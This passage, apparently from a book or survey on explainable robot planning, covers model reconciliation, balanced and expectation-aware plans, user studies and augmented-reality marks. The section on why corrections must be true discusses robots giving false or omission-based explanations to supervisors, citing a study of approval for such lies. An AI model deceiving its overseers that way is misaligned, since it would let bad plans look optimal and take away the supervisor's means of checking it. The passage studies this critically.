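In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor. Each saw 12 maps with a route and had to judge whether the route was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty. They were also told they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible. Everyone received $10 and a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their score.

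Most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But after a complete explanation the correct answer was always "optimal", so someone who merely found explanations reassuring would also have scored well. A few maps provide a better test, because some participants received an explanation that covered only the actions in the robot's plan. This showed that the route worked but not that it was the best. Most of these participants still chose correctly, which suggests they used the explanation's content. The study had no comparison group that judged the same routes without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

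### Trading corrections against effort

When the radio link is poor or the supervisor is busy with other teams, it could be better for a rescue robot to take a slightly worse route that needs less explaining. Similarly, a household robot that has just had a software update could reveal its new abilities a few at a time and keep doing some jobs the old way.

In a balanced plan, the robot chooses its plan π and its explanation E together. It looks for the pair with the lowest value of

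|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R))

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the part in brackets is the extra cost to the robot compared with its optimal plan. The plan has to work in M_R and be optimal in M_H + E. A higher α makes the robot's effort count for more, so the robot explains more and compromises less. (In the formula for explicable planning, a higher α had the opposite effect.)

In the damaged building, the route through the gaps requires three corrections to the supervisor's beliefs and has no extra plan cost. Clearing the rubble requires only one correction, that the corridor is blocked, but has a plan cost 5 higher. The robot therefore clears the rubble if α is below 0.4. Even at α = 0, it has to give that one correction, because the route the supervisor expects is impossible.

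The second study with the 27 participants included some balanced and explicable plans. Their average lengths and costs show how α changes the choice:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost to robot | Extra cost | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

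The explicable plan has the lowest total when α is below about 0.13, where 10.5α = 1 + 3α. The balanced plan has the lowest total from there up to α = 0.5, where 1 + 3α = 2.5. Above 0.5, the robot does best to take its optimal route and explain it in full. These figures are only illustrative, because the averages come from different sets of maps. On a single map, the switches could come at quite different values of α, or there might be no balanced plan at all.

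To find a balanced plan, the robot runs much the same search as before, but continues until it reaches a model whose lowest-cost plan is also optimal in M_R, keeping the best combination it has seen. The search doesn't depend on α, so the robot can search once and choose again whenever α changes. Sreedharan and colleagues later gave separate weights to the cost of the plan, the cost of the explanation and any remaining inexplicability, and made each correction an action that the robot can schedule within its plan.

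Chakraborti and colleagues also looked at how often the 27 participants asked for explanations. Participants asked about optimal and balanced plans roughly equally often, since both looked wrong on the old map, so balanced plans shortened the explanations but did not reduce the number of requests. Participants asked considerably less often about explicable plans, but still did so about a third of the time, even though these plans were optimal on the participants' maps.

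The researchers attribute this to the game, which encouraged caution, and to the difficulty people have in checking whether a route is the best one. The payment rules support the first reason. Someone who asked for an explanation on all 12 maps and judged every route correctly would score 12 × 45 = 540 points, exactly enough for the highest bonus. Since people could ask every time without losing money, they might ask less often where explanations take up time they need.

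Participants also fell into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more readily. The researchers suggest a robot should learn a separate α for each person. Some of the published counts are puzzling. Twenty-seven people with 12 maps each would make 324 judgements, but the paper reports results from 382 cases that required explanations, and lists the balanced and explicable plans separately.

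### When the robot doesn't know what the supervisor believes

The 2017 method assumes that the robot knows M_H exactly. This is fairly reasonable if the supervisor is using a map that the robot also has, though the supervisor may have heard news by radio since. It is much less reasonable in a home. Besch and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, because users would have to describe everything they believe.

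One reply is to let the robot be uncertain about parts of M_H. If k items are uncertain, M_H has 2^k possible versions. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a rescue robot that can't use its hands and is unsure of four things, which gives 16 versions: whether the supervisor thinks each of two paths is usable, whether the supervisor knows the robot can't use its hands, and whether the supervisor knows that clearing rubble requires hands. A conformant explanation is a single set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in every version.

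The robot can check two versions instead of all 16: one in which every uncertain item makes the task as easy as possible, and one in which every uncertain item makes it as hard as possible. A plan that works in the hardest version works in all of them, and if no better plan exists in the easiest version, none exists in any of them.

A conformant explanation may include things the supervisor already knows, which can be annoying. The robot can avoid this by first asking, for example, whether the supervisor knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the supervisor does, the robot may not need to explain anything.

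*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) describes another approach, in which the robot chooses what to explain without a model of the user (M_H). People receive various messages about the robot and then label each step of a plan as explicable or not. A program learns to predict these labels, and the robot looks for the least burdensome set of messages that the program predicts will make every step explicable. This works only if new users have roughly the same beliefs as the people who supplied the training data.

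Besch and colleagues use a user's question as evidence of what the user believes. Someone who asks why the wheelchair-mounted arm can't grasp the greenish cup evidently thinks the robot knows about the cup and could pick it up. A language model compares the question with the robot's list of known objects, its record of the current scene, and its lists of available and blocked actions, then reports the mismatch that explains the problem.

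The researchers tested this on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The answers were correct in all the cases where the robot hadn't located an object, and in 79% of those where an action's precondition wasn't met. Many of the errors came from the robot's internal names. It had stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. One of the researchers and the same language model graded the answers, and the system hasn't been tested in a user study. It also only explains why a single action is unavailable, which is easier than explaining why a whole plan is the best one.

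### When the supervisor can't tell which plan is best

Even if the robot knows M_H exactly, a complete explanation is guaranteed to work only for someone who can find the optimal plan in the corrected model. The errand with six stops showed that not everyone can. The participants who asked for explanations of routes that were already optimal on their maps may have had the same difficulty.

The robot can give a shorter explanation if the supervisor names the alternative they have in mind. Suppose a second corridor is also blocked but looks open on the old map. A complete explanation has to mention it if it would otherwise look like a better route, even if the supervisor has never considered it. If the supervisor asks only about the first corridor, the robot can leave the second one out. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into a new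 constraint on the planning problem. A supervisor who asks why the robot doesn't use the stairs could then see what happens if it has to use them.

Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest explaining the plan in a simplified model that contains only the facts needed to answer the question, which leaves the person less to work out. But they concede that researchers are still far from an accurate model of how people reason, so a robot can't reliably predict how difficult an explanation will be.

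*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions the requirement that a plan be optimal before a robot can explain it. Hybrid systems combine separate decisions with continuous changes, such as a draining battery, and optimal planning for them is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. A supervisor who only has to approve a route may be satisfied to know that it is safe and not much worse than the alternatives.

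### Why the search takes so long

Each additional difference doubles the number of possible models. The 2017 paper measured the effect on four block-stacking problems, two of which were:

| Differences between the models | Easiest problem (seconds) | Hardest problem (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 109.4 |
| 7 | 7.3 | 600.1 |
| 10 | 48.4 | 6,849.9 |

The last figure is almost two hours, far too long for a supervisor waiting for an answer. Searching for a balanced plan has the same problem. In a simulated bartending task, the search took 19 seconds with two differences and 93 minutes with ten.

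Chakraborti and colleagues tried replacing the test for optimality with three quicker checks. First, the robot's plan has to work in the corrected model. Second, the corrections have to make that plan more efficient or make the plan the person expected impossible. Third, every action has to contribute something that a later action or the goal needs. These checks saved hardly any time in the block-stacking and rover problems. In two of the package-delivery problems, they cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but the explanations had only three of the five corrections needed for a complete one.

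In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020) instead write both models as sets of logical statements and look for the fewest statements from the robot's set that would let the person deduce the conclusion. Whenever a candidate explanation fails, the algorithm finds a group of statements, at least one of which must appear in any successful explanation. The next candidate is the smallest set that contains at least one statement from every group found so far.

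In the damaged building, the first three failures would show that the explanation has to mention the corridor and both gaps. The fourth candidate would then be correct, whereas the original search has to check at least 12 models. Vasileiou and colleagues report that their method is much faster than the 2017 search when explanations are long or the models differ a lot. But they also show that the underlying problem is hard. Deciding whether an explanation of a given length exists belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP-complete ones.

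### Why corrections have to be true

Every step in the search moves M_H closer to M_R, so the robot can tell the supervisor only what its own model contains. The robot is therefore honest, but it can still be wrong. If it has mistaken a shadow for rubble, it will report that a clear corridor is blocked.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this condition, a robot could give explanations it knows to be false. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people recruited online what they thought of such explanations. In the scenario, a teammate asks a rescuer about a roundabout route. An honest explanation would have to list several piles of rubble, but the rescuer could also justify the route with one false statement about a door. Some participants imagined telling this lie to a human teammate, some imagined telling it to a robot, and some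 judged a robot that told it to a human.

Participants were divided, with about 60% approving when the listener was a robot. When they were told that the teammate would later find out, approval fell in both groups with a human listener but not in the group with a robot listener. Participants were much more positive about a true summary, that the two halves of the building aren't connected on that side. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it, although it didn't describe how the rescuer had chosen the route. So a robot can sometimes be brief without saying anything false.

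Corrections would also be much less useful if they didn't have to be true. A true correction always reduces the number of differences between the robot's model and the supervisor's, but a false one can add to them. If the robot invented an obstacle, the supervisor might keep another team away from a usable door, and the robot would have to take the invented obstacle into account in everything it said later. The supervisor would also lose a way of checking the robot, because the robot could make a bad plan look optimal by inventing facts. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) warns that people would lose trust in explanations if robots gave only false ones.

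True corrections can still mislead by what they leave out. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could be seen as lying by omission if it takes advantage of what a person doesn't know to keep its explanations short. This applies especially to balanced plans. A robot that clears the rubble truthfully tells the supervisor that the corridor is blocked. The supervisor concludes that clearing the rubble is the best option, but the robot knows of a better route through the gaps. If the supervisor later learns about the gaps, the explanation will no longer justify the plan.

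## A rescue robot that plans when to speak and when to show

A supervisor can learn about a damaged building by watching the robot as well as by listening to it. If the robot opens a door that the supervisor thought was locked, it doesn't need to say that the door was unlocked. The 2017 search for explanations can't use this, because it treats every correction as a message.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) made messages part of the plan. Each message is an action with a penalty, like driving down a corridor, and ordinary actions can also change what the supervisor believes. The planner looks for the combination of moving, speaking and showing with the lowest total penalty. The researchers call the result a self-explaining plan, because some of its actions explain the others.

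In their example, a rescue robot has to get from point P1 to point P17. The supervisor has three false beliefs about the building:

| Place | What the supervisor believes | What the robot knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path from P16 to P17 | clear | blocked |
| Path from P2 to P3 | blocked by fire | clear |
| Door at P8 | locked | unlocked |

The supervisor expects the robot to follow a corridor through P16 to P17. The robot's best route goes through P2 and P3 instead. It could also use the door at P8, or clear rubble between P5 and P6 that the supervisor knows about.

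### Two copies of every fact

The researchers merge M_R and M_H into one planning problem, using a technique from epistemic planning, which deals with what agents know and believe. They add three things:

- Every fact p gets a second copy, B(p), which is true when the supervisor believes p.
- Every part of an action or goal that the supervisor is wrong about gets a switch, which records whether the robot has corrected it.
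- Every possible correction becomes a message, which flips a switch or changes a believed fact.

The robot can perform an action only if it works in M_R and the supervisor believes that it works. Take the action of moving from P1 to P2. The robot has to be at P1, and the path has to be clear. Suppose the supervisor thinks the robot can drive over debris, so they don't realise that the path has to be clear. The merged action then has four conditions:

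| Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| at P1 | The robot is at P1. |
| B(at P1) | The supervisor believes the robot is at P1. |
| clear P1–P2 | The path is clear. |
| switch → B(clear P1–P2) | If the supervisor has learned that the path must be clear, they also believe that it is. |

The move updates both copies of the robot's position. The matching message is that the robot can make this move only if the path is clear. Sending the message has no conditions, and its only effect is to turn the switch on.

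While the switch is off, the fourth condition holds whatever the supervisor believes about the path. Turning it on can make the move harder to justify, because if the supervisor thinks there is debris on the path, the robot now has to correct that belief too. A message like this is more useful for ruling out a move that the robot isn't going to make, such as a shortcut the supervisor sees over some debris.

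A message can also turn a switch off. If the supervisor wrongly thought that the robot needed a key card for some corridor, the switch for that requirement would be on until a message corrected the mistake.

The planner can place messages anywhere in the plan. The researchers suggest requiring the robot to send any message about an action before it first performs that action, so that the supervisor doesn't have to reinterpret what they have already seen. There can also be conditions on when the robot can send a message. For instance, a robot whose radio works only near the entrance would have to send all its messages from there.

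### What the supervisor learns from a door

The robot can try the door at P8 even if it is locked, but the door will open only if it is unlocked. A supervisor who sees it open can work out that it was unlocked. The planner therefore gives the action two extra effects: the supervisor believes that the door is open and that it was unlocked.

The researchers apply the same rule to other actions. If an action's effect depends on a condition, an observer who sees the effect comes to believe that the condition was met. They suggest using this rule only for facts that the plan hasn't used before, so that the robot doesn't rely on the supervisor to reason back through everything it has done. Designers can add other inferences by hand, including what people learn from movements that show a robot can't do something.

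These inferences depend on the supervisor watching the robot. If the robot sends its plan for approval before setting off, the supervisor hasn't seen the door open, so the robot may have to say that the door is unlocked.

### How the price of a message changes the route

In the example, clearing the rubble costs 50, going through the door costs 20, and every other physical action costs 10. The route through P2 and P3 takes eight moves, so it costs 80. The door route costs 70 for seven moves, 10 for opening the door, and 20 for going through it, for a total of 100.

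On either route, the robot has to say that the path from P16 to P17 is blocked. On the route through P2 and P3, it also has to say that the path between those two points is clear. On the door route, opening the door replaces this second message.

| Route | Cost of physical actions | Messages | Total if a message costs 1 | Total if a message costs 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through P2 and P3 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 280 |
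| Through the door | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 |

(The door plan printed in the paper leaves out the move from P14 to P18, which the robot needs to make. Without that move, the total would be 190 instead of 200.)

The door route saves one message but takes 20 more units of physical effort. The robot therefore takes the door route when sending a message counts as more than 20 units of effort, and its best route when it counts as less. If the supervisor couldn't learn anything from seeing the door open, the door route would also need two messages, and the route through P2 and P3 would always be better.

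With the door plan, the supervisor may still wonder briefly why the robot is approaching a door they think is locked. The planner doesn't count this confusion, because it evaluates the plan by what the supervisor believes at the end.

In their book on explainable AI, Sreedharan and colleagues say that the cost of a message should ideally include the difficulty of understanding it, as well as the robot's own effort. A designer can also set message costs so that the robot never gives up its best plan to reduce them. This requires the combined cost of all possible messages to be less than the difference in cost between the robot's best plan and its next best. If all physical actions have whole-number costs, this difference is at least 1.

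### A route that works may not look like the best one

The robot never uses the path from P16 to P17, but on both routes it has to tell the supervisor that the path is blocked, because the supervisor has to believe that the robot's route is the best one available. The earlier method's minimally complete explanations meet the same requirement.

The merged problem alone doesn't ensure this, because it requires only that the supervisor believe each action will work. If each message adds 1 to a plan's total, the lowest total among plans that meet this requirement is 81, for the route through P2 and P3 with one message saying that the path between them is clear. The supervisor would accept that the route works but would still think the corridor was better.

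The researchers therefore add a test. When the planner finds a plan that reaches the goal, it also computes an optimal plan in the corrected M_H. If the robot's plan is not optimal in that model, the planner rejects it and keeps searching. The planner can save the optimal plan for each set of corrections, since it depends only on what the supervisor believes.

They also tried replacing this requirement with a penalty for plans that look worse than necessary. With messages weighted at 100, the robot again took the door route but didn't mention the blocked path, evidently because the penalty was smaller than the message's weight. The supervisor was left wondering why it hadn't used the corridor.

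### What the complexity theorem promises

The paper proves that finding a valid solution to an expectation-aware problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. The proof relies on the merged problem growing only in proportion to the original models.

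*A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning* (2019), a summary for a wider audience, describes planning with the observer's expectations as "theoretically no harder" than ordinary planning. This is true of the worst case, but the time needed for a particular problem may differ. If the robot can make ten corrections by flipping switches, each situation it might be in now has up to 2^10 = 1,024 versions. The earlier search also had 1,024 possible models to consider with ten differences, but merging lets the planner use its usual shortcuts to avoid looking at most of the versions.

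The theorem also covers only valid solutions, in which the supervisor believes that the plan works. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) explain in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that convincing the supervisor that the plan is the best one requires more. The robot has to find corrections that leave no better plan in M_H, including plans that neither it nor the supervisor has thought of. Even checking whether a given plan is optimal is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

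### Where merging the models saved time

Sreedharan and colleagues compared their 2019 method with the earlier search for balanced plans. They used 15 problems from each of five standard planning domains:

| Domain | Solved by new method | Average time (seconds) | Solved by earlier search | Average time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 13 | 569 | 13 | 2,319 |
| Elevator | 15 | 59 | 1 | 3,382 |
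| Gripper | 5 | 2,302 | 6 | 2,094 |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2,740 | 2 | 3,159 |
| Satellite | 2 | 3,187 | 0 | 3,600 |

The new method solved 39 of the 75 problems, and the earlier search solved 22. Most of this difference comes from the elevator problems. The new method did slightly worse on Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The researchers point out that the models in the Gripper problems had only five differences instead of the usual ten. But the package-delivery problems in Driverlog also had five, and the new method did better there.

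The paper gives a time limit of 30 minutes and says that unsolved problems counted as 1,800 seconds. This can't be right, because many of the averages are higher. The limit seems to have been an hour, since the average was 3,600 seconds in the domain where the earlier search solved nothing.

The comparison somewhat understates the new method's advantage, because the earlier search was an approximate version that considered only one optimal plan for each model and could miss a better combination of plan and explanation. However, all messages had to come at the start of the plan, so the results don't show how long the planner would need to decide when to speak.

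Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) show that the earlier kind of search is still competitive when explanations are short. They describe the problem as a contest between two planners. The first chooses the corrections and carries out the robot's plan in the corrected M_H. The second tries to find a shorter plan in the same model. The corrections are a good explanation if the robot's plan works and the second planner can't find a shorter one.

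They tested this on 100 problems, in 20 groups of five, with a 30-minute limit. Both the contest method and a simple search through corrected models solved all 100, and each was faster on average in ten groups. On the two largest sets of air-travel problems, the contest method took about five and a half minutes, while the simple search took less than one. The models had only five differences, so there were at most 32 versions to check, and most explanations needed three corrections or fewer. The simple search was slower on the block-stacking problems, which tended to need longer explanations.

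The method of Vasileiou and colleagues, which builds explanations from groups of necessary statements, solved 70 of the problems. A third approach, which had the planner account for every possible shorter sequence of actions, solved only 18. All these methods explain a plan the robot has already chosen, so none could make the robot take the door route to avoid sending a message.

Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test their 2019 planner on people. They relied on earlier studies that had separately tested explanations, balanced plans, explicable plans and informative movements. In *Planning with mental models*, the journal article on this approach, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024) report that user studies with a search-and-reconnaissance robot support the approach's usefulness.

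### When the robot is unsure what the supervisor believes

The 2019 method assumes that the robot knows exactly what the supervisor believes, and that the supervisor is certain about every fact, rightly or wrongly. It includes only one level of belief, so the robot can't reason about what the supervisor thinks the robot knows. It also assumes that the robot can predict exactly what the supervisor will see. If the video link failed as the robot opened the door, the robot would carry on as if the supervisor knew the door was unlocked.

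Hanni and Zhang dropped the first assumption in 2021 by having the robot track the probability of each model the observer might have. They tested their method on 60 people, who watched the schedule of a driverless taxi. The taxi had to collect four guests, and the more distant ones paid double. The researchers told participants it was early morning, which led them to expect light traffic, but the traffic was heavy.

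| Plan | Payoff to the taxi | What participants came to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 5.2 | mixed views |
| Explicable | −2.4 | light traffic |
| Based on tracking beliefs | 4.2 | heavy traffic |

The third plan collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones. Participants inferred from this that traffic was heavy, which corrected their belief without a message. They also reported a lower workload than with the optimal plan (p = 0.016). The difference from the explicable plan was less certain (p = 0.064).

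Hanni and Zhang's planner can't send messages. If the taxi could have reported heavy traffic, it might have kept its optimal plan and earned 1.0 more, so the message would have been worth sending if doing so subtracted less than 1.0. This assumes people who knew about the traffic would have accepted that plan. The method also requires a complete list of the models the observer might have, and it assumes the observer sees every action.

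### When the person leaves the room

People often miss part of what a robot does. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) describes a planner that tracks what a person can see or infer, and adds messages only to correct false beliefs that affect the task. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) adds a second level of belief, so the robot also accounts for what the person thinks the robot may have done while they were away.

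In one example, a person and a robot are sorting cubes from two tables into two boxes, and cubes from different tables have to go into different boxes. While the person goes to the other table to fetch a white cube, the robot puts a red cube in box 1. As far as the person knows, the red cube could now be in box 1, in box 2, in the robot's hand or still on the table. When the person returns, they can see that it isn't on the table or in the robot's hand. If the boxes are transparent, they can also see which box it is in.

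If the boxes are opaque, the person doesn't know where to put the white cube, but they know that the robot does, so they can ask it. If they wait instead, the robot can tell them that box 2 is empty. When there is also a yellow cube to sort, the robot can hold on to it until the person returns and then put it in box 1 while they watch. This shows them where the red cube must be, just as opening the door informed the rescue supervisor.

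Planning for all these possibilities can take a long time. With two cubes and opaque boxes, the planner needed about 14 seconds. With three cubes and up to four robot actions while the person was away, it needed almost three and a half hours. The robot can do this planning in advance, but the researchers recommend the method only for short, face-to-face interactions. They had not yet finished testing it with users. They assume the person knows what the robot can do and may be wrong only about the current situation.

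### When the robot can't be sure of being seen

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*, introduced a type of planning problem in which the robot considers what an observer will infer and each action can have several possible outcomes. They designed it as a simpler alternative to a fully general model of agents reasoning about one another, because the general model is hard to solve. The observer's beliefs can take any probability from 0 to 1, so Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, make the calculation more manageable by using a regular grid of possible beliefs.

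*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends this approach to observers who see only part of what happens. A robot can then choose a path where the observer will see it. The rescue robot, for example, might choose a door in view of a working camera. But this framework assumes the robot knows what the observer has seen, so it wouldn't help a robot that hadn't noticed its video link was down.

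## A block-stacking robot that marks its plans on the workspace

A robot that shares a table with someone can attach its messages to the objects they concern. In *Projection-Aware Task Planning and Execution for Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), the observer wears a HoloLens, a Microsoft headset that adds three-dimensional images to the wearer's view of the room. The robot stacks lettered and coloured blocks. It can make an arrow appear above a block it is going to pick up, or a cross on one that the person won't be able to use.

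Such marks can help with two problems. One is ambiguity, where the robot has several sensible plans and the observer may not know which one it has chosen, even when M_H matches M_R. The other is inexplicability, as in the coffee errand.

### Which word is the robot spelling?

Suppose the robot is going to spell BRAT, but it could also use the blocks on the table to spell BOAT or COAT. Before it moves, the observer can't tell which word it will spell. If an arrow appears above the R, the observer can tell that the word is BRAT, because neither of the other words contains an R.

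The robot could show the whole word instead, but then a designer would have to create a new image for every goal, whereas a pick-up arrow works for any task that involves picking things up. Knowing the goal also doesn't always reveal the plan, because there may be several ways to reach the goal.

The arrow means only that the robot will pick up the block at some point, so pick-up arrows can't distinguish CAT from ACT, which use the same letters. Another kind of mark shows that something will be true later, such as a block being in use, but not when.

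To choose a mark, the robot compares its plan with all the plans the observer might expect. For each block r, it calculates

Σ use(r, i) × share(r, i)

Here use(r, i) is 1 if the robot's plan occupies block r at step i and 0 if it doesn't, and share(r, i) is the proportion of possible plans that occupy the block at that step. The sum covers all the steps. The robot marks the block with the lowest total. If the three words are equally likely, and each block counts as occupied only while the robot is placing it, the totals are:

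| Block | Words that use it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | BRAT, BOAT | 2/3 |
| R | BRAT | 1/3 |
| A | all three | 1 |
| T | all three | 1 |

The robot isn't going to use the O or the C, so their totals are 0 and it has to leave them out. The result also depends on when a block counts as occupied. If a block stays occupied until the word is finished, R counts for three steps and T for only one. Both then total 1, even though T appears in every word. Dividing by the number of steps would fix this.

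When the person is also building something, the robot instead picks the block with the highest total, calculating the share from the person's possible plans. In Chakraborti and Sreedharan's example, the robot and the person each have to make ART, RAT or COB. The robot has chosen ART, so it marks the A as unavailable, which leaves COB for the person. By the formula, marking the R or the T would work equally well, since they appear in the same two words as the A.

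The person can also respond through the headset. In one demonstration, the robot plans to use a green block, but the person claims it by pinching the air in front of it. The robot changes its plan to use an orange block and moves its arrow there, so they settle the conflict before either reaches for the green block.

### Choosing a word that is easy to announce

So far, the robot has chosen its plan first and the mark afterwards. In projection-aware planning, it chooses them together, looking for the lowest value of

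α × C(π) + β × E(Π)

C(π) is the cost of the plan. E(Π) measures the observer's uncertainty as the entropy of the plans that are still possible. If those plans are equally likely, the entropy is 0 bits for one plan, 1 bit for two, and 2 bits for four.

Suppose the robot may spell BAT, CAT or ACT, which all take the same effort. An arrow on the B leaves BAT as the only possible word, while an arrow on the C leaves both CAT and ACT possible. The robot spells BAT because it can announce that word with a single arrow.

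Now add BRAT to the list. The B appears in two words, so it no longer identifies BAT, but the R appears only in BRAT. If each letter costs 2 (an invented figure), the choices are:

| Word and mark | Cost | Words still possible | Uncertainty (bits) | Total at α = 1, β = 1 | Total at α = 1, β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAT, arrow on B | 6 | BAT, BRAT | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| CAT, arrow on C | 6 | CAT, ACT | 1 | 7 | 9 |
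| BRAT, arrow on R | 8 | BRAT | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot spells the longer word once β is more than twice α. More arrows wouldn't make the shorter words unambiguous, because BRAT contains every letter of BAT, and CAT and ACT share all their letters. The robot can choose a word that is easier to announce only because any word on the list will do. It couldn't spell BRAT if someone had asked for BAT.

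In Chakraborti and Sreedharan's demonstration, the robot marked the C and spelled a short word when α was 100, and marked the R and spelled BRAT when α was 1,000. The formula implies the opposite, since a higher α penalizes the extra letter more. Their written explanation agrees with the formula, so they may have swapped the two values in the figure.

Calculating the entropy at every step of the search would take too long, so the planner drafts a rough plan for each word, much as the tower-building robot did, and counts how many drafts include the announced action. The count is 1 for the R and 2 for the B or C, so the robot still switches to BRAT when β is twice α. However, the planner adds the count only when it considers a mark, so a plan with no marks has no penalty for ambiguity, although it leaves all four words possible. Even with this shortcut, the researchers limited each plan to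 two or three marks to save time.

A mark also restricts what the robot can do next. The planner accepts only plans that keep every promise the robot has made, so after showing an arrow on the R, the robot can't spell BAT to save effort. This restriction makes the arrow informative, because a mark, like the spoken announcement in the coffee errand, would be weak evidence if robots with other plans also showed it.

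But the robot can't always follow the plan it has marked. The R might fall off the table, or the person might claim it. The robot then has to withdraw the arrow and plan again, and the formula includes no penalty for the confusion this causes. A robot that works among people who often take its blocks might do better to announce less or later.

### Marking what the robot can't reach

In the example of inexplicability, a person asks the robot for a tower of three blocks with the red one on top. The red block is sitting on a yellow one, and a green block and a blue block stand nearby. The person expects the robot to put green on blue and then red on green, which takes four actions. But the robot can't reach the blue block. It lifts the red block off the yellow one, puts it on the table, stacks yellow on green and finally puts red on top, which takes six actions. (The printed plan puts red on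 green at the end, which can't be right because yellow is already there.)

To the person, the robot seems to be wasting time by putting down the block it should be stacking. The robot therefore marks the blue block with an error symbol that means "not reachable". This is model reconciliation using a picture instead of a sentence. With the blue block ruled out, no plan takes fewer than six actions, so the robot's plan is now optimal in M_H too.

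An arrow on the yellow block would have been accurate and would have helped the person foresee the next few steps, but it wouldn't have explained why the robot was ignoring the blue block. The mark that would explain this belongs on a block the robot never touches.

People seem to want this kind of information. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports an online experiment in which participants watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. They weren't told that the cup was slightly out of the robot's reach. In some of the six versions, the robot hinted at the reason with arm movements or a shake of the head. In every version, participants thought the robot should explain itself.

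A headset could also show the robot's whole reach at all times. *Shared Affordance-awareness via Augmented Reality for Proactive Assistance in Human-robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a system that maps which areas and objects the robot and the person can each reach. The person could then work out the problem with the blue block without help, but would have much more to look at than one symbol.

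Chakraborti and Sreedharan demonstrate all their examples on video but report no user study. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a mark for something a robot can't do. Their robot, Pepper, has a field of view of only about 54 degrees, while people can see more than 180. Forty-one participants had to get four objects to build a toy aeroplane. They asked the robot for each object they thought it could see, and said they would get the others themselves.

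| What the headset showed | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66% |
| Deeper eye sockets on the robot | 85% |
| Blocks beside the robot's eyes | 71% |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the robot's view | 95% |

The blocks on the table worked best, which supports putting a mark where the person needs the information. Practice may have helped a little, because each participant saw only one of the last two displays and always saw it after the others. But nobody told participants whether their guesses were right.

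The panels were meant to show where the robot's view was blocked, but some participants took them for beams of light and concluded that the robot could see only what was inside them. The panels looked transparent because the headset adds light to the scene and can't hide real objects. Participants who saw the panels rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average, slightly higher than with any other display, so a person who misreads a mark may feel no need to ask about it.

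### Seeing where the arm will go

There is more evidence on marks that show a robot's movements. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged 14 movements in three ways. A headset showed them a trail of virtual arms along the planned path, and a monitor showed the same trail in a computer model of the scene. Without either display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

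| | Headset | Monitor | Watching the arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Average time per judgement | 11.95 seconds | 19.39 seconds | not comparable |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |

Half of the movements led to collisions, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Participants were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the monitor or when watching the arm, but they were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than when watching the arm. They always watched the arm first, so lack of practice may explain part of their lower score there. The comparison between the headset and the monitor is fairer because the researchers alternated the order of those two.

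The conference paper reports that the headset raised accuracy by 16% and reduced the time by 62%. The journal version, *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019), gives 15% and 38%, although the averages are the same in both. The journal's figure for time is correct, because the headset saved 7.44 seconds, which is 38% of the time people took with the monitor and 62% of the time they took with the headset. Accuracy rose by ten percentage points, or about 15% of the monitor's score.

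*Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* compared still and moving marks, using a projector instead of headsets. Twenty-two people each sorted 12 cubes while a robot sorted six from the same table. The projector showed a red disc on the robot's next cube, an animated robot that moved one second ahead of the real one, both, or neither.

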